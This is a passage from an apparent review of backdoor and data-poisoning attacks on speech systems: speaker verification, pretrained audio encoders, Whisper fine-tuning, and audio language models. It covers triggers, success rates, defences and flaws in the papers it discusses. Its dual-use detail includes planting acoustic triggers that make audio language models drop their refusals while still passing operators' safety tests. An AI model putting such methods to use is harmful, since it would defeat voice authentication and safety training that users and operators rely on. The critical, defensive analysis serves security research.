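On unpoisoned models, the same approach worked at most 4% of the time. But this comparison leaves out how much an attacker can gain from 20 attempts without any backdoor. Suppose the attacker plays recordings of 20 different strangers, and each has an independent 5.3% chance of passing, which is the equal error rate of the poisoned d-vector model on TIMIT. The chance that at least one passes is

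$$1-(1-0.053)^{20}\approx 0.66$$

or slightly more than the attack achieved. At VoxCeleb's 13.0%, the same calculation gives 94%, far above the attack's 52.0%. The real figures would probably be lower, because a customer with an unusual voice is hard for all 20 strangers to match. Zhai and colleagues also chose the threshold that minimised the sum of false acceptances and false rejections, where the two rates need not be equal. Even so, 20 ordinary voices would have been a much more demanding baseline than 20 tones on a clean model.

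The approach may not scale either. Fortier, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition*, report that it was unsuccessful on large datasets such as VoxCeleb2, which has 5,994 training speakers. Zhai and colleagues had about 28 training speakers per cluster on TIMIT. Even with 25 clusters, VoxCeleb2 would have about 240 speakers in each, so each tone would have to represent a much wider range of voices.

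### One voice that matches everyone

In *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2022) assumed an attacker who controls both the training process and the data. A Siamese network processes two recordings with the same weights and compares the resulting embeddings. During poisoned training, the network also learns to match the attacker's voice to everyone else's.

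A third dimension makes this possible, although it looks impossible in the two-dimensional example. Suppose four customers at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° have voiceprints tilted upwards, each with the coordinates (0.6 cos θ, 0.6 sin θ, 0.8). An attacker whose embedding points straight up, at (0, 0, 1), has a similarity of 0.8 with all four and passes the threshold of 0.75. Neighbouring customers have a similarity of only 0.64 with each other and opposite ones 0.28, so the system still tells them apart. Real embeddings have far more dimensions (256 in this study), which leaves plenty of room to separate voices.

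The trick has a limit, though. If the attacker's average similarity to a large number of customers is s, the customers' average similarity to each other must be at least about s². To pass as nearly everyone while the customers stay distinguishable, the attacker therefore needs roughly

$$T<s<\sqrt{T}$$

When T is 0.75, this is an average similarity between 0.75 and 0.87. Above 0.87, the average similarity between two customers also exceeds the threshold.

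Zhao and colleagues tried two ways of training the backdoor into a d-vector network. The first, replacing some speakers' recordings with the attacker's, worked at most 36.1% of the time, probably because the ordinary loss pushes different speakers apart and pushed the attacker's recordings apart along with them. The second added a separate loss term that rewarded similarity between the attacker and each speaker's average, and it worked much better. They poisoned between 1% and 25% of training batches, and the second method still had a high success rate at 1%.

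| What the attacker plays | Success rate, TIMIT | Success rate, VoxCeleb | Equal error rate, TIMIT and VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings chosen at random from the attacker's speech | 91.0% | 74.8% | 4.6% and 13.9% |
| A fixed set of recordings | 92.0% | 87.4% | 4.5% and 14.4% |
| Copies of a single recording | 87.8% | 83.1% | 4.8% and 14.3% |

The paper's text pairs the 87.4% success rate with an equal error rate of 13.9%, but that error rate is for the randomly chosen recordings, which succeeded less often. The clean baselines of 4.3% and 12.0% match those of Zhai and colleagues, who used fewer VoxCeleb speakers, so it is uncertain how much the backdoor increases errors for ordinary users.

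The attacker had ten attempts and needed only one to pass, so the success rate of a single attempt is hard to judge from the first two rows. In the last row, the ten attempts were copies of the same recording. They should all get the same score, so one attempt should work about as well as ten. This row is therefore the best evidence in the study that a single recording can match most customers who weren't in the training data.

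### MasterKey's average voice

*MasterKey* aims for the same result by poisoning data, without access to the victim's model. The researchers ran a surrogate model on the training speakers, computed each speaker's average embedding, and looked for the embedding closest to all these averages, which is roughly an average voice. From this starting point, training has to move each speaker's embedding only a little to bring it near the trigger.

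A speech generator then produced a sentence of about three seconds in that voice. The researchers added this sentence, the trigger, to every training speaker's recordings under that speaker's own label, so that a speaker with 100 seconds of audio had 15 seconds of the trigger. They fine-tuned six existing models on the poisoned data, enrolled 310 people who were not in that data, and played the trigger to each account. A similarity above 0.75 counted as a success.

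In the table, the first figure after poisoning is for a loss that compares recordings with speakers' averages, and the second is for an ordinary classification loss.

| Model | Attack success before poisoning | Attack success after | Equal error rate before | Equal error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-vector | 0% | 100%, 100% | 4.75% | 5.67%, 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5%, 100% | 9.37% | 8.46%, 11.2% |
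| ResNet-50 | 4.68% | 78.3%, 75.5% | 6.37% | 8.7%, 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4%, 74.1% | 7.83% | 6.8%, 9.1% |
| AERT | 0% | 77.8%, 72.1% | 11.3% | 7.5%, 16.6% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6%, 70.7% | 5.56% | 9.63%, 12.4% |

The abstract reports a 100% success rate with 15% poisoning, but only two of the six models reached it. Two others, VGG-M and ECAPA, accepted the trigger for more than half of the customers before any poisoning, because in those models an average voice is already close to many people's voiceprints. The backdoor added at most 15.5 points to ECAPA's rate.

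The fixed threshold is a more serious problem because networks differ in how similar they make two strangers' embeddings, so 0.75 may be strict for one and lax for another. The equal error rates don't show how many ordinary impostors would pass at 0.75, because each applies only at the threshold where that network's false-acceptance and false-rejection rates are equal.

One of the paper's experiments suggests that the number could be large. The researchers poisoned a model with recordings of 500 TIMIT speakers and enrolled all 921 speakers from a different dataset, LibriSpeech. The trigger passed for all 921, with an average similarity of 0.92. By the relation above, the enrolled speakers' average similarity to one another must have been at least 0.92², or about 0.85. A new recording scores somewhat lower than a stored average, but many ordinary strangers would probably have passed as well.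 A bank that noticed strangers passing would raise the threshold, and the trigger might then fail. To find out whether it would, the researchers would have to set the threshold on ordinary speech for each poisoned model and then test the trigger.

The amount of poisoning mattered much more for some networks than for others. On d-vector, the attack failed completely when the trigger made up less than 9% of the audio, or when fewer than 75% of the speakers had the trigger in their data. Three other networks still accepted the trigger for roughly 40% of customers with 1% poisoning. The number of people in the poisoned data also mattered. The trigger passed for 201 of the 921 LibriSpeech customers when that data included 100 TIMIT speakers, and for 862 when it included 300.

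The researchers poisoned 53 models in total and enrolled the same 310 people in each. The abstract's figure of 16,430 enrolled speakers is therefore the number of person-model pairs.

*MasterKey* also has the most realistic delivery tests of the four attacks. Besides feeding the trigger to the models as a file, the researchers played it through a loudspeaker to an iPhone between 0.2 and 1 metre away. On four poisoned models, the trigger mostly passed for more than 80% of the customers. For the telephone test, they poisoned the data with a version of the trigger altered to simulate a phone line, with added noise, a telephone's frequency range and a coarser resolution of 6 bits. They then played the original trigger into one phone and fed the models the audio received by another, since they had no server that answered calls. The paper reports the result both as 80% on all six models and as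 an average of over 60%. Without the simulated phone line, the attack did considerably worse.

The paper reports better results for the attack than for the tone clusters of Zhai and colleagues, but its figures for the clusters are identical to the ones Zhai and colleagues published. It lists their VoxCeleb results in the LibriSpeech column, so that part of the comparison is between different datasets.

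Because the trigger is close to the average voice, a defender can remove it by computing the average embedding of the dataset and deleting the recordings closest to it. In a test with 50 triggers among 2,550 recordings, this removed all the triggers and no clean speech. An attacker who expected this defense could move the trigger away from the average, but it would then probably match fewer customers.

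### Clicks and similar voices

Fortier and colleagues attacked speaker verification by poisoning the data used to train an ECAPA-TDNN network for speaker identification. The data came from VoxCeleb2. Their triggers were 220-millisecond recordings of everyday clicks, such as those of pens and computer mice, placed at random positions. Each click had its own target speaker. They added the click to 20% of the recordings of 100 or 250 other people and relabeled those recordings with the target's name.

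In speaker identification, an attack with a single target succeeded 97.49% of the time with 0.85% of the data poisoned. With 50 targets and 16.63% poisoned, the average success rate was between 60% and 69%, depending on the loudness of the clicks, but it varied widely between targets. The paper's abstract cites a rate of up to 95.04%, which is for the best target. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point, from 92.17%. The network rarely confused one click with another, but when 20 targets all shared the same click, it output the intended target only 5.08% of the time.

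The clicks were about as loud as the speech. Anyone who played a poisoned recording could hear them, so the attack relies on people mistaking them for background noise. Success rose with the paper's signal-to-noise ratio, and the paper concludes from this that louder clicks worked better. Under the usual definition, though, a higher ratio would mean a quieter click.

To attack speaker verification, the attacker needs a stand-in for the victim, because the victim isn't in the training data. Fortier and colleagues used the training speaker whose embedding was most similar to the victim's, assuming that a click that moves a recording towards one will also move it towards the other. They used ordinary recordings to set the threshold near the point where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal, and counted each attempt separately.

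When the researchers reused the 20 targets from an identification experiment, the best available victims had voice similarities of 0.33 to 0.73 to their stand-ins, and success rates were mostly below 20%. They then searched 1,211 enrolled speakers for the 20 pairs with the most similar voices, which scored from 0.75 to 0.98, and trained a new backdoor for them. The attack succeeded over 90% of the time for several of the pairs above 0.80 but failed for others. The two voices in the 0.98 pair might belong to one person who appears in both datasets, in which case the attack would be close to ordinary identification.

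Few victims would be that vulnerable, since most enrolled speakers' closest match in the training data scored between 0.50 and 0.70. The attacker also needs a recording of the victim to find the stand-in before poisoning the data, and could use that recording to clone the victim's voice instead.

### Lockouts, liveness checks and prompted phrases

A bank's phone system may limit failed attempts, test whether the voice is live, or ask the caller to repeat a phrase. None of the four studies tested its attack against any of these measures, and the studies allowed different numbers of attempts.

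| Attack | Threshold | Poisoning rate | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate | Equal error rate, clean and poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone clusters, Zhai and colleagues | Fewest total errors | 15% | 20 | 45.0–63.5% | 3.1–12.0%; 4.0–15.7% |
| Universal identity, Zhao and colleagues | Based on total errors | 1–25% of batches | 10 | Up to 92.0% | 4.3% and 12.0%; 4.5% and 14.4% |
| Average voice, *MasterKey* | Fixed at 0.75 | 15% in the main test | 1 | 70.7–100% | 4.75–11.3%; 5.67–16.6% |
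| Clicks, Fortier and colleagues | Near equal error | About 17% | 1 | Mostly below 20%; over 90% for some similar pairs | 2.38%; 2.55–2.61% |

A lockout would limit the tone-cluster attack most. If the attacker could play only five of the 20 tones, chosen at random, the 63.5% success rate could fall to about 16%, or by less if several tones worked for the same customer. NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines allow five consecutive failures with a biometric, then require a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, up to a total of 50. Under these rules, an attacker could still play all 20 tones with about seven and a half minutes of waiting. *MasterKey* needs one attempt per account, so an attacker using it could move on to the next customer.

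The guidelines rule out voice comparison. For the biometrics they allow, no more than one impostor in 10,000 may pass. The thresholds in these studies were probably far more lenient, since the equal error rates were 2% or more. A stricter threshold would reject more impostors and more triggers, but nobody measured how many more triggers.

Liveness checks should have a good chance of stopping *MasterKey*, because the attacker plays synthetic speech aloud as the trigger. A pure-tone trigger should fail even a basic check for speech. A person who talks normally while clicking a pen would pass both checks. But Fortier and colleagues added their clicks digitally, so it is unknown whether a real click would activate the backdoor.

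Asking the speaker for a randomly chosen phrase would stop an attacker who has only a fixed recording. Kamel and colleagues recommend such prompts for future defences, and note that some systems already ask for a phrase before a high-value transaction. However, the *MasterKey* experiments suggest that an attacker who could generate the requested phrase quickly might still pass. A model poisoned with one sentence also responded to three others in the same synthetic voice, with a median similarity of about 0.8.

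The universal identity could be the hardest to stop, because its trigger is the attacker's own voice. An attacker who speaks live and repeats whatever the system asks would satisfy both checks. But Zhao and colleagues measured success with recordings they had used in training, so they didn't show that the backdoor accepts a new sentence.

The bank could block a trigger that matches everyone by comparing each caller with a few dozen unrelated voiceprints as well as the claimed one, and refusing anyone who matches most of them. Many verification systems already use a similar comparison to adjust their scores, so testing *MasterKey* and the universal identity against it would require no new equipment.

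## Pretrained speech models and audio language models

A speech foundation model is a large network pretrained on unlabelled audio. It acts as an encoder, turning a recording into a sequence of vectors. A company that wants to verify callers, transcribe their calls and flag the angry ones can download a model that someone else has pretrained and train a small network on top of it for each task, instead of training three networks from scratch. The small networks turn the vectors into a decision about the caller's identity, a transcript or an emotion label.

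A backdoor in one encoder can end up in many products that use it. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes a simple attack in which the attacker downloads a popular encoder, alters it, uploads the altered copy to a public repository and waits for developers to build on it.

### Transcribing first or taking audio directly

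Some voice assistants use a transcribe-first pipeline, in which a model with a speech encoder transcribes the user's speech and a language model receives only the text. The text doesn't show who spoke, how fast or in what mood, so an angry voice can't trigger a backdoor in the language model. A backdoor in the transcriber can still change the words the language model receives, but the owner can find the changes by reading the transcripts.

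An audio language model has no transcription step. Its encoder produces vectors, a small network called the connector converts them into the form the language model uses for text, and the language model answers. As Krčo and colleagues point out, information about the voice survives the whole way, so a trigger can change the answer without leaving a transcript that would reveal it. (Their own attack, which one person's ordinary voice sets off, works on both designs.)

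### FAB: one backdoor for many tasks

An attacker who uploads an encoder doesn't know what developers will use it for, so can't choose a target label. An emotion detector or a speaker-verification system, for example, has no label for the word "off". FAB, the attack by Yun and colleagues, doesn't need a target label because it erases the information that the encoder would normally pass on.

The two attacked encoders, HuBERT and WavLM, learn from speech without transcripts. During pretraining, a clustering program sorts short frames of audio into groups of similar sounds. The training program then hides parts of each recording, and the network predicts which group each hidden frame belongs to. The group numbers are called pseudo-labels because no person assigned them.

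FAB continues the training with two losses:

$$L_{\text{FAB}}=\kappa\,L_{\text{back}}+L_{\text{benign}}$$

The weight κ is 1,000. The loss L_back, which applies to recordings with the trigger, measures the cosine distance between the encoder's output at a chosen layer and a fixed vector v, whose entries are all 1. As this loss falls, the encoder gives nearly the same output for these recordings whatever the person said, so the networks built on top receive almost no information about the speech.

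The loss L_benign keeps the encoder useful on ordinary recordings by repeating the pretraining task:

$$L_{\text{benign}}=-\sum_{t\in M}\log\frac{\exp\big(\text{sim}(o_t,e_{z_t})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{c}\exp\big(\text{sim}(o_t,e_c)/\tau\big)}$$

Here M is the set of hidden frames, o_t is the encoder's output for frame t, z_t is the frame's pseudo-label, e_c is the centre of group c, and τ is a scaling constant. (The paper leaves out the minus sign, evidently by mistake.)

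An outside attacker usually can't compute this loss, because publishers often release the encoder without the group centres, and the attacker doesn't have the pretraining recordings or their pseudo-labels. Yun and colleagues built substitutes by running the original encoder on about 115 hours of other public speech and clustering its last-layer outputs. They used the cluster centres as e_c and labelled each frame with its nearest centre. An attacker with the real pretraining material did only slightly better. The amount of speech mattered more. With half the speech, the backdoor still produced a word error rate of 81.6% on triggered speech, but with a quarter the rate was only 25.4%.

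The attack's success also depended on which layer it targeted. Some downstream networks use only the encoder's last layer, while others use a weighted mix of all layers. When Yun and colleagues forced the last layer towards v, transcription collapsed, but a speaker-identification model still named 74.3% of speakers correctly with the trigger present, because the earlier layers still carried information about the voice. Forcing the fourth transformer layer cut this to 0.7%. Targeting the third layer barely worked against transcription, for no obvious reason, so an attacker would probably have to try several layers on public benchmarks, as Yun and colleagues did.

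### Nine tasks and a siren

The triggers were recordings of a siren, a flute, an oboe and a barking dog. Yun and colleagues added them at random positions, 10 dB weaker than the speech. They then built models for nine tasks on the altered encoder. These are the results for HuBERT with the siren:

| Task and measure | Clean, no siren | Clean, siren | Backdoored, no siren | Backdoored, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
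| Transcription, word error rate | 11.4% | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Phoneme recognition, error rate | 5.6% | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
| Command words, accuracy | 95.7% | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | 81.9% | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 5.8% | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
| Who spoke when, error rate | 6.3% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |
| Speaker's intent, accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
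| Emotion, accuracy | 62.0% | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| English to German, BLEU (higher is better) | 15.9 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |

The other three sounds also ruined transcription, with word error rates of 96.0% to 99.7%, and WavLM gave similar results to HuBERT. The other sounds harmed verification less, with equal error rates of 15.6% to 19.1%. The backdoor was hardest to hide in speaker identification, where accuracy without the trigger fell by 5 points with the siren backdoor and by nearly 12 with the bark. A developer who compared the altered encoder with the original on that task could notice the drop.

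FAB degrades a model's output without letting the attacker choose what the output will be. A siren can make a transcriber produce nonsense, but not a specific phrase such as "unlock the door". In speaker verification, the siren would probably cause a genuine customer to be rejected, because the altered recording would no longer resemble the stored voiceprint. An attacker can therefore use FAB to disable a system at a chosen moment, and its results aren't comparable with the success rates of attacks that produce a particular label.

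### The siren played aloud

Yun and colleagues also played 204 recordings from a loudspeaker to a microphone a metre away. The siren came either from the same loudspeaker as the speech or from a second one on the opposite side of the microphone. The figures are word error rates.

| Input | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| File, speech only | 11.22% | 11.46% |
| File, speech and siren | 13.77% | 99.88% |
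| Played aloud, speech only | 15.30% | 16.56% |
| Played aloud, one loudspeaker | 25.11% | 80.71% |
| Played aloud, two loudspeakers | 24.84% | 82.74% |

Playing the siren aloud weakened the attack, but the backdoored transcriber was still too inaccurate to use. The siren alone raised the clean model's error rate by nearly 10 points, so the fairest measure of the backdoor's effect is the gap between the backdoored and clean models' error rates, about 56 to 58 points.

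The siren was also much more noticeable in the room than in the files. Yun and colleagues made it sound about as loud as the speech, but during playback the level in the room rose from about 60 dB to about 80 dB, far above ordinary conversation. Although the trigger lasted only a second and sirens are a familiar sound, one that loud indoors would get people's attention.

To guard against accidental activation, Yun and colleagues built a version that needs a beep followed by a bark. With both sounds in that order, the word error rate was 81.9%. It was 11.9% with the beep alone, 14.9% with the bark alone and 12.5% with the bark before the beep. This shows that an encoder can learn the order of two sounds, which makes accidental activation much less likely. Yun and colleagues didn't test whether a different siren or another dog would set off the simpler backdoors.

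### What fine-tuning removes

The paper's claim that FAB survives fine-tuning is weaker than it sounds. For most of the tasks, developers usually freeze the encoder's weights and train only the network on top, which would not remove the backdoor.

Transcription is the exception, because developers sometimes retrain the whole model for it. Yun and colleagues' usual setup used 10 hours of transcribed speech and 25,000 training updates, and the backdoor survived. With at least 80 hours of speech and 80,000 updates, the word error rate on triggered recordings fell below 20%, but training took about 13 times as long. An attacker who used 200 hours of speech to plant the backdoor regained some of the effect, but only when the developer had 60 hours or less.

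They describe this remedy as expensive, but it seems affordable for English transcription, since the encoder has only 95 million parameters and large collections of transcribed speech are free. Cost is a stronger objection for languages and tasks with little labelled speech.

Two defences that need fewer resources did badly. Pruning, which removes parts of the network that seem unnecessary for clean speech, brought the triggered error rate down to 37.3% at the highest setting but doubled the error rate on ordinary speech to 23.4%. Deleting a share of the input frames didn't help.

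### Choosing the words

An attacker who wants a model to output particular words has to influence the stage at which it learns to write text. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) poisoned the data used to fine-tune Whisper. In their scenario, a laboratory downloads a free dataset to adapt the model so that a robot vehicle can follow spoken instructions. Seven people recorded 100 instructions each. With copies that contained background noise, the training set had 1,700 clips.

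The triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and a forklift's reversing alarm that sounded either two or three times. The researchers attached a trigger to the beginning or end of a clip and added a phrase such as "shut down" or "move forward and stop" to its transcript. The speaker's own words stayed in the transcript. This distinguishes the attack from those that replace the whole transcript, and from *GhostWord*, which ties each trigger to a single word to avoid leaving a cluster of identical transcripts.

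With 5% of the clips poisoned, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time when a trigger came before or after speech. The length of the phrase made no consistent difference. Most of the sounds also worked when nobody was speaking, so the robot would receive a command that nobody had spoken. The hydraulic lift sound succeeded barely 60% of the time on its own, perhaps because it resembled the industrial noise in the clean training clips. The word error rate on ordinary instructions changed by less than half a percentage point. All of these tests used audio files.

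### Voice activity detection

As a remedy, Bartolini and colleagues put a voice activity detector, Silero VAD, in front of Whisper. It scores each 32- or 64-millisecond piece of audio on its resemblance to speech, and the program discards pieces that score below a threshold. Lowering the volume before scoring helped because it reduced the scores for other sounds but barely changed those for speech.

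This almost eliminated the attacks that used the finger snap and the hydraulic lift. The car horn was harder to remove, and when it followed speech, the attack's success rate fell only from about 90% to about 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suspect that the cause is the detector's memory. Each score depends partly on the pieces before it, so a sudden noise after a long sentence can still get a high score.

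Stricter filtering also removes real speech. The word error rate rose from 1% without the detector to about 4% at the recommended setting and 9.5% at worst. The 1% is unusually low, probably because speakers in the test clips read instructions that also appeared in the training clips. Processing was still faster than real time, so a robot could use the defence live.

### Refusals in audio language models

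Developers train audio language models to refuse harmful requests. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that made three such models answer these requests when the recording had a particular acoustic feature. Their dataset, AudioSafe, contains 2,000 harmful requests covering nine kinds of risk, such as fraud and malware. In 5% of the training examples, they added the feature and replaced the refusal with a harmful answer. They also mixed in 1,000 ordinary conversations to keep the models useful.

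| Trigger | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | MiniCPM-o | Average with Silero VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| Emotion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76.3% |
| Background noise | 82.0% | 98.0% | 86.0% | 1.3% |
| Accent | 34.3% | 40.7% | 78.2% | 41.7% |
| Volume | 6.2% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

Speed, emotion and noise all worked well as triggers. Volume hardly worked, probably because the models normalise it. How well accent worked varied from model to model. With only 3% of the examples poisoned, the emotion trigger succeeded more than 90% of the time on every model.

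The paper's "clean accuracy" is the share of harmful requests that the model still refuses when the trigger is absent, so it doesn't measure how well the model answers ordinary questions. On AudioSafe, it was between 97.9% and 100% for the speed, emotion and noise triggers.

When the trigger was an accent, the same measure suggests that there was often no real backdoor. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers to 53% of the requests in the trigger accent, but they also failed to refuse about 45% of the requests without it. The training had mostly weakened their refusals in general, which an owner would soon notice by testing a few harmful requests.

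Voice activity detection predictably did little against speed or emotion triggers, because it keeps the speech that carries them. Its success against noise triggers is more surprising, because Lin and colleagues describe the noise as mixed into the speech. Perhaps the models had learned to respond to noise in the pauses, or the preprocessing did more than remove pauses.

Another defence, Fine-Mixing, blends the backdoored model's weights with those of a clean model. On Qwen2-Audio it removed the emotion and noise backdoors but left the speed backdoor working 65% of the time. On Qwen2.5-Omni it damaged the model, which began to give irrelevant answers.

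The attack makes most sense against a hosted service. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can remove its refusals by fine-tuning it and needs no trigger. On a hosted service, a backdoor would let the attacker get harmful answers by speaking quickly, while the model still passed the operator's safety tests. But the operator would probably discover the backdoor if ordinary fast talkers also triggered it, and Lin and colleagues didn't measure how often they do.

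### Which part carries the backdoor

A developer may get the parts of an audio language model from different places. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues, 2025) tested which parts can carry a backdoor. Several of these researchers also worked on the click attack on speaker verification. Their model joined a WavLM Large encoder to TinyLlama, a small language model, through a three-layer connector. It could transcribe a recording and estimate the speaker's emotion, age and gender.

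The trigger was a typewriter click lasting 220 milliseconds, as loud as the speech. One click made the model answer "angry" when asked about the emotion. In transcription, a single click affected only the nearby part of the transcript, so replacing the whole transcript with "This is a malicious sentence" required clicks throughout the recording.

The researchers then gave some parts poisoned training data and kept others clean:

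| Set-up | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All parts learn from poisoned data | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Clean encoder, other parts learn from poisoned data | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Clean connector, other parts learn from poisoned data | 98.7% | 96.3% |
| Clean language model, other parts learn from poisoned data | 97.2% | 84.0% |
| Only the encoder learns from poisoned data | 95.9% | 90.1% |
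| Only the connector learns from poisoned data | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Only the language model learns from poisoned data | 0.0% | 57.1% |
| Poisoned encoder reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0.0% | 63.5% |
| Poisoned connector reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0.0% | 19.1% |
| Poisoned language model reused, other parts retrained on clean data | 0.0% | 17.2% |

Keeping any one part clean offered almost no protection if the other two were trained on poisoned data. The encoder could carry the backdoor nearly on its own, while the language model carried it least effectively.

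Retraining the other parts on clean data helped much more. It removed the transcription backdoor entirely, whichever poisoned part the developer had reused. The emotion backdoor survived only when the reused part was the encoder. The 19.1% and 17.2% for the other two parts are close to chance for six emotions. The emotion results are noisy, though, since accuracy on clean recordings ranged from 46.4% to 70.6% between set-ups.

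Fortier and colleagues compared the encoder's outputs with and without the click. For transcription, the two outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.62, but after passing through the retrained connector they were almost identical again. For emotion, the similarity recovered only to 0.93, so some of the trigger's effect remained. They suggest that clean training easily overrides a false transcript, whereas several emotions can be plausible for the same recording.

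Another, simpler reason may be that an encoder can push a language model towards an answer it already gives much more easily than towards a sentence it has never learned. The clean data used to retrain the model often has "angry" as the answer, but never "This is a malicious sentence".

This would also help to explain why FAB survives when a developer trains new parts on top of the encoder. FAB doesn't depend on those parts producing a particular output. It removes the information about the speech from the encoder's output, so later layers can't recover it. In the click attack on transcription, the encoder's output apparently still contained the information about the words, since the retrained connector could recover it.

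### How current the tested models are

The four studies mostly used small or older models. HuBERT dates from 2021, and the FAB tests used the base versions of both encoders. Bartolini and colleagues chose the smallest Whisper, which has 39 million parameters, while the largest has more than a billion. TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, is small by the standards of late 2026. The audio language models that Lin and colleagues attacked came out in 2024 and 2025. None of the four studies tested the newer Qwen3-Omni or Voxtral, or a closed commercial voice assistant.

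The age of the encoders is a minor objection, because developers keep reusing old encoders and many leading speech models share the architecture of HuBERT and WavLM. Age matters more for the refusal results, since newer audio language models may have had different safety training. There is little evidence on whether size protects a model, but it suggests that larger models are more vulnerable. The voice-activated backdoor of Krčo and colleagues fired on 99.5% of the target's clips with Whisper-large and 90.2% with Whisper-medium.

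## Triggers that need no attacker at the scene

Playing a trigger aloud requires a loudspeaker within range of the victim's microphone. TrojanRoom needs no equipment, but the attacker still has to speak in the right room. An attacker can avoid both requirements by choosing a trigger that will already be present when someone uses the system, such as a common background noise or the user's own voice.

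### Waiting for the right noise

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) used ambient noise as the trigger in *Opportunistic Backdoor Attacks*. Lan and colleagues call the choice of noise the central part of the attack. The attacker works out which sound is most likely to occur around the target system and uses it to poison the training clips. This requires a lot of access beforehand, including knowledge of the victim's model and the ability to change labels.

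When Cai and colleagues reran the attack with 1% of the training clips poisoned, it succeeded 99.2% to 99.98% of the time across four networks and two sets of command words. In all eight tests, it had the highest success rate of the six attacks they compared but also the lowest clean accuracy, 0.7 to 3.1 points below a clean model's.

None of the poisoned clips sounded natural to the ten listeners. Someone checking the training data could notice the added noise, but this matters much less once the system is in use, because the noise is then an actual sound in the room.

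These success rates apply only to clips that contain the noise, and Lan and colleagues point out that the noise might not occur for a long time. If someone gives a voice assistant 20 commands a day and the noise overlaps 1 command in 200, the backdoor would fire about once every ten days. If the noise overlaps 1 in 10, it would fire twice a day, often enough for the owner to notice. The attacker also can't choose which command the noise will change, so the attack is better suited to causing disruption than to unlocking a door at a particular time.

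### One person's voice

An attacker can target a specific person by using their voice as the trigger. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to misbehave whenever one particular person speaks and to transcribe everyone else normally. That person only has to talk, whereas voice-conversion attacks use software to put a chosen voice into a recording.

Their main target was the actor Judi Dench, because VoxCeleb2 has 59 recording sessions of her, enough to keep 20 sessions out of training and test the backdoor on 190 clips from them. They planted the backdoor with two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes generated by a voice-cloning model. On Whisper-medium, the two real minutes alone gave a success rate of 72.6%, and adding the cloned speech raised it to 90.2%. Using four or six real minutes instead of two made almost no difference.

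### Two phases of training

In the first phase, the attacker continues training the speech-to-text model on LibriSpeech, using 28,539 recordings of 251 people reading audiobooks. The loss has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{transcription}}+0.3\,L_{\text{speaker}}$$

To compute the second part, a temporary classifier averages the encoder's output over the recording and predicts which of the 251 people is reading. The attacker deletes the classifier afterwards, so the finished model has its original structure. An audio language model doesn't need an added classifier, because the attacker can train it to answer with the reader's identity.

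In the second phase, the attacker plants the backdoor by replacing the transcripts of the target's 20 minutes of speech with the desired output and repeating these clips twelve times in the training mix. The rest of the mix is 120 clips from each of 16 other people and 2,000 LibriSpeech recordings, all with their ordinary transcripts.

The first phase helps because transcription training teaches a model to give the same words the same transcript whoever says them. Information about the voice survives in the encoder but has little influence on the output. A simple linear classifier could identify Dench from the encoder's last layer with about 98% accuracy, with or without the first phase, but the first phase made her identity more prominent. After both phases, it accounted for 72% of the variance along the main direction in which the encoder's outputs differed, compared with below 1% when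 Krčo and colleagues spent all the training steps on the second phase.

They also tested whether the backdoor uses this information. They took 16 clips that triggered the backdoor in the two-phase model but not in the one-phase model, and copied the output of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the one-phase model. The backdoor then fired on 12 of the 16 clips. Copying a late layer's output in the other direction stopped the backdoor in the two-phase model.

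For a fixed output phrase, though, the first phase did not increase the success rate, which was 83.5% with it and 84.9% without it. It reduced the word error rate on LibriSpeech from 5.43% to 4.15%, but this comparison favors the first phase, which trains on LibriSpeech. There is better evidence from a harder task, adding or removing a negation in what the target says, where the first phase raised the success rate from 12.6% to 35.0% and lowered the error rate on two collections that neither phase had used. A control that kept the extra LibriSpeech training but dropped the speaker loss would show how much of this improvement comes from learning to identify speakers.

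### Who sets it off

In the main tests, the backdoored models output "I am hacked" instead of whatever the target said. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model | Dench | Other people in VoxCeleb2 | FLEURS recordings | Average for four other targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 59.8% |
| Parakeet, from NVIDIA | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 32.0% |
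| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.5% | 20.5% |

The success rates of 90.2% and 97.0% in the paper's abstract are for Dench, whose voice worked much better than the others. In repeated training runs on Whisper-medium, average success rates for the other four actors ranged from 49.9% for Dev Patel to 67.7% for Michael Sheen. On the newer audio language models Qwen3-Omni and Voxtral, the averages across these four were only 18.0% and 19.0%.

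Larger models were more vulnerable within the Whisper family, where the average for the four actors rose from 25.9% on the small version to 86.8% on the large one. The Qwen models showed the opposite pattern, so size alone doesn't predict the risk.

The two Qwen2.5 models also output "I am hacked" for many FLEURS recordings, none of which were of Dench. These false triggers account for most of the increase in the models' word error rates, since that transcript gets nearly every word wrong. An owner who tested either model on a few dozen ordinary recordings would almost certainly find the backdoor.

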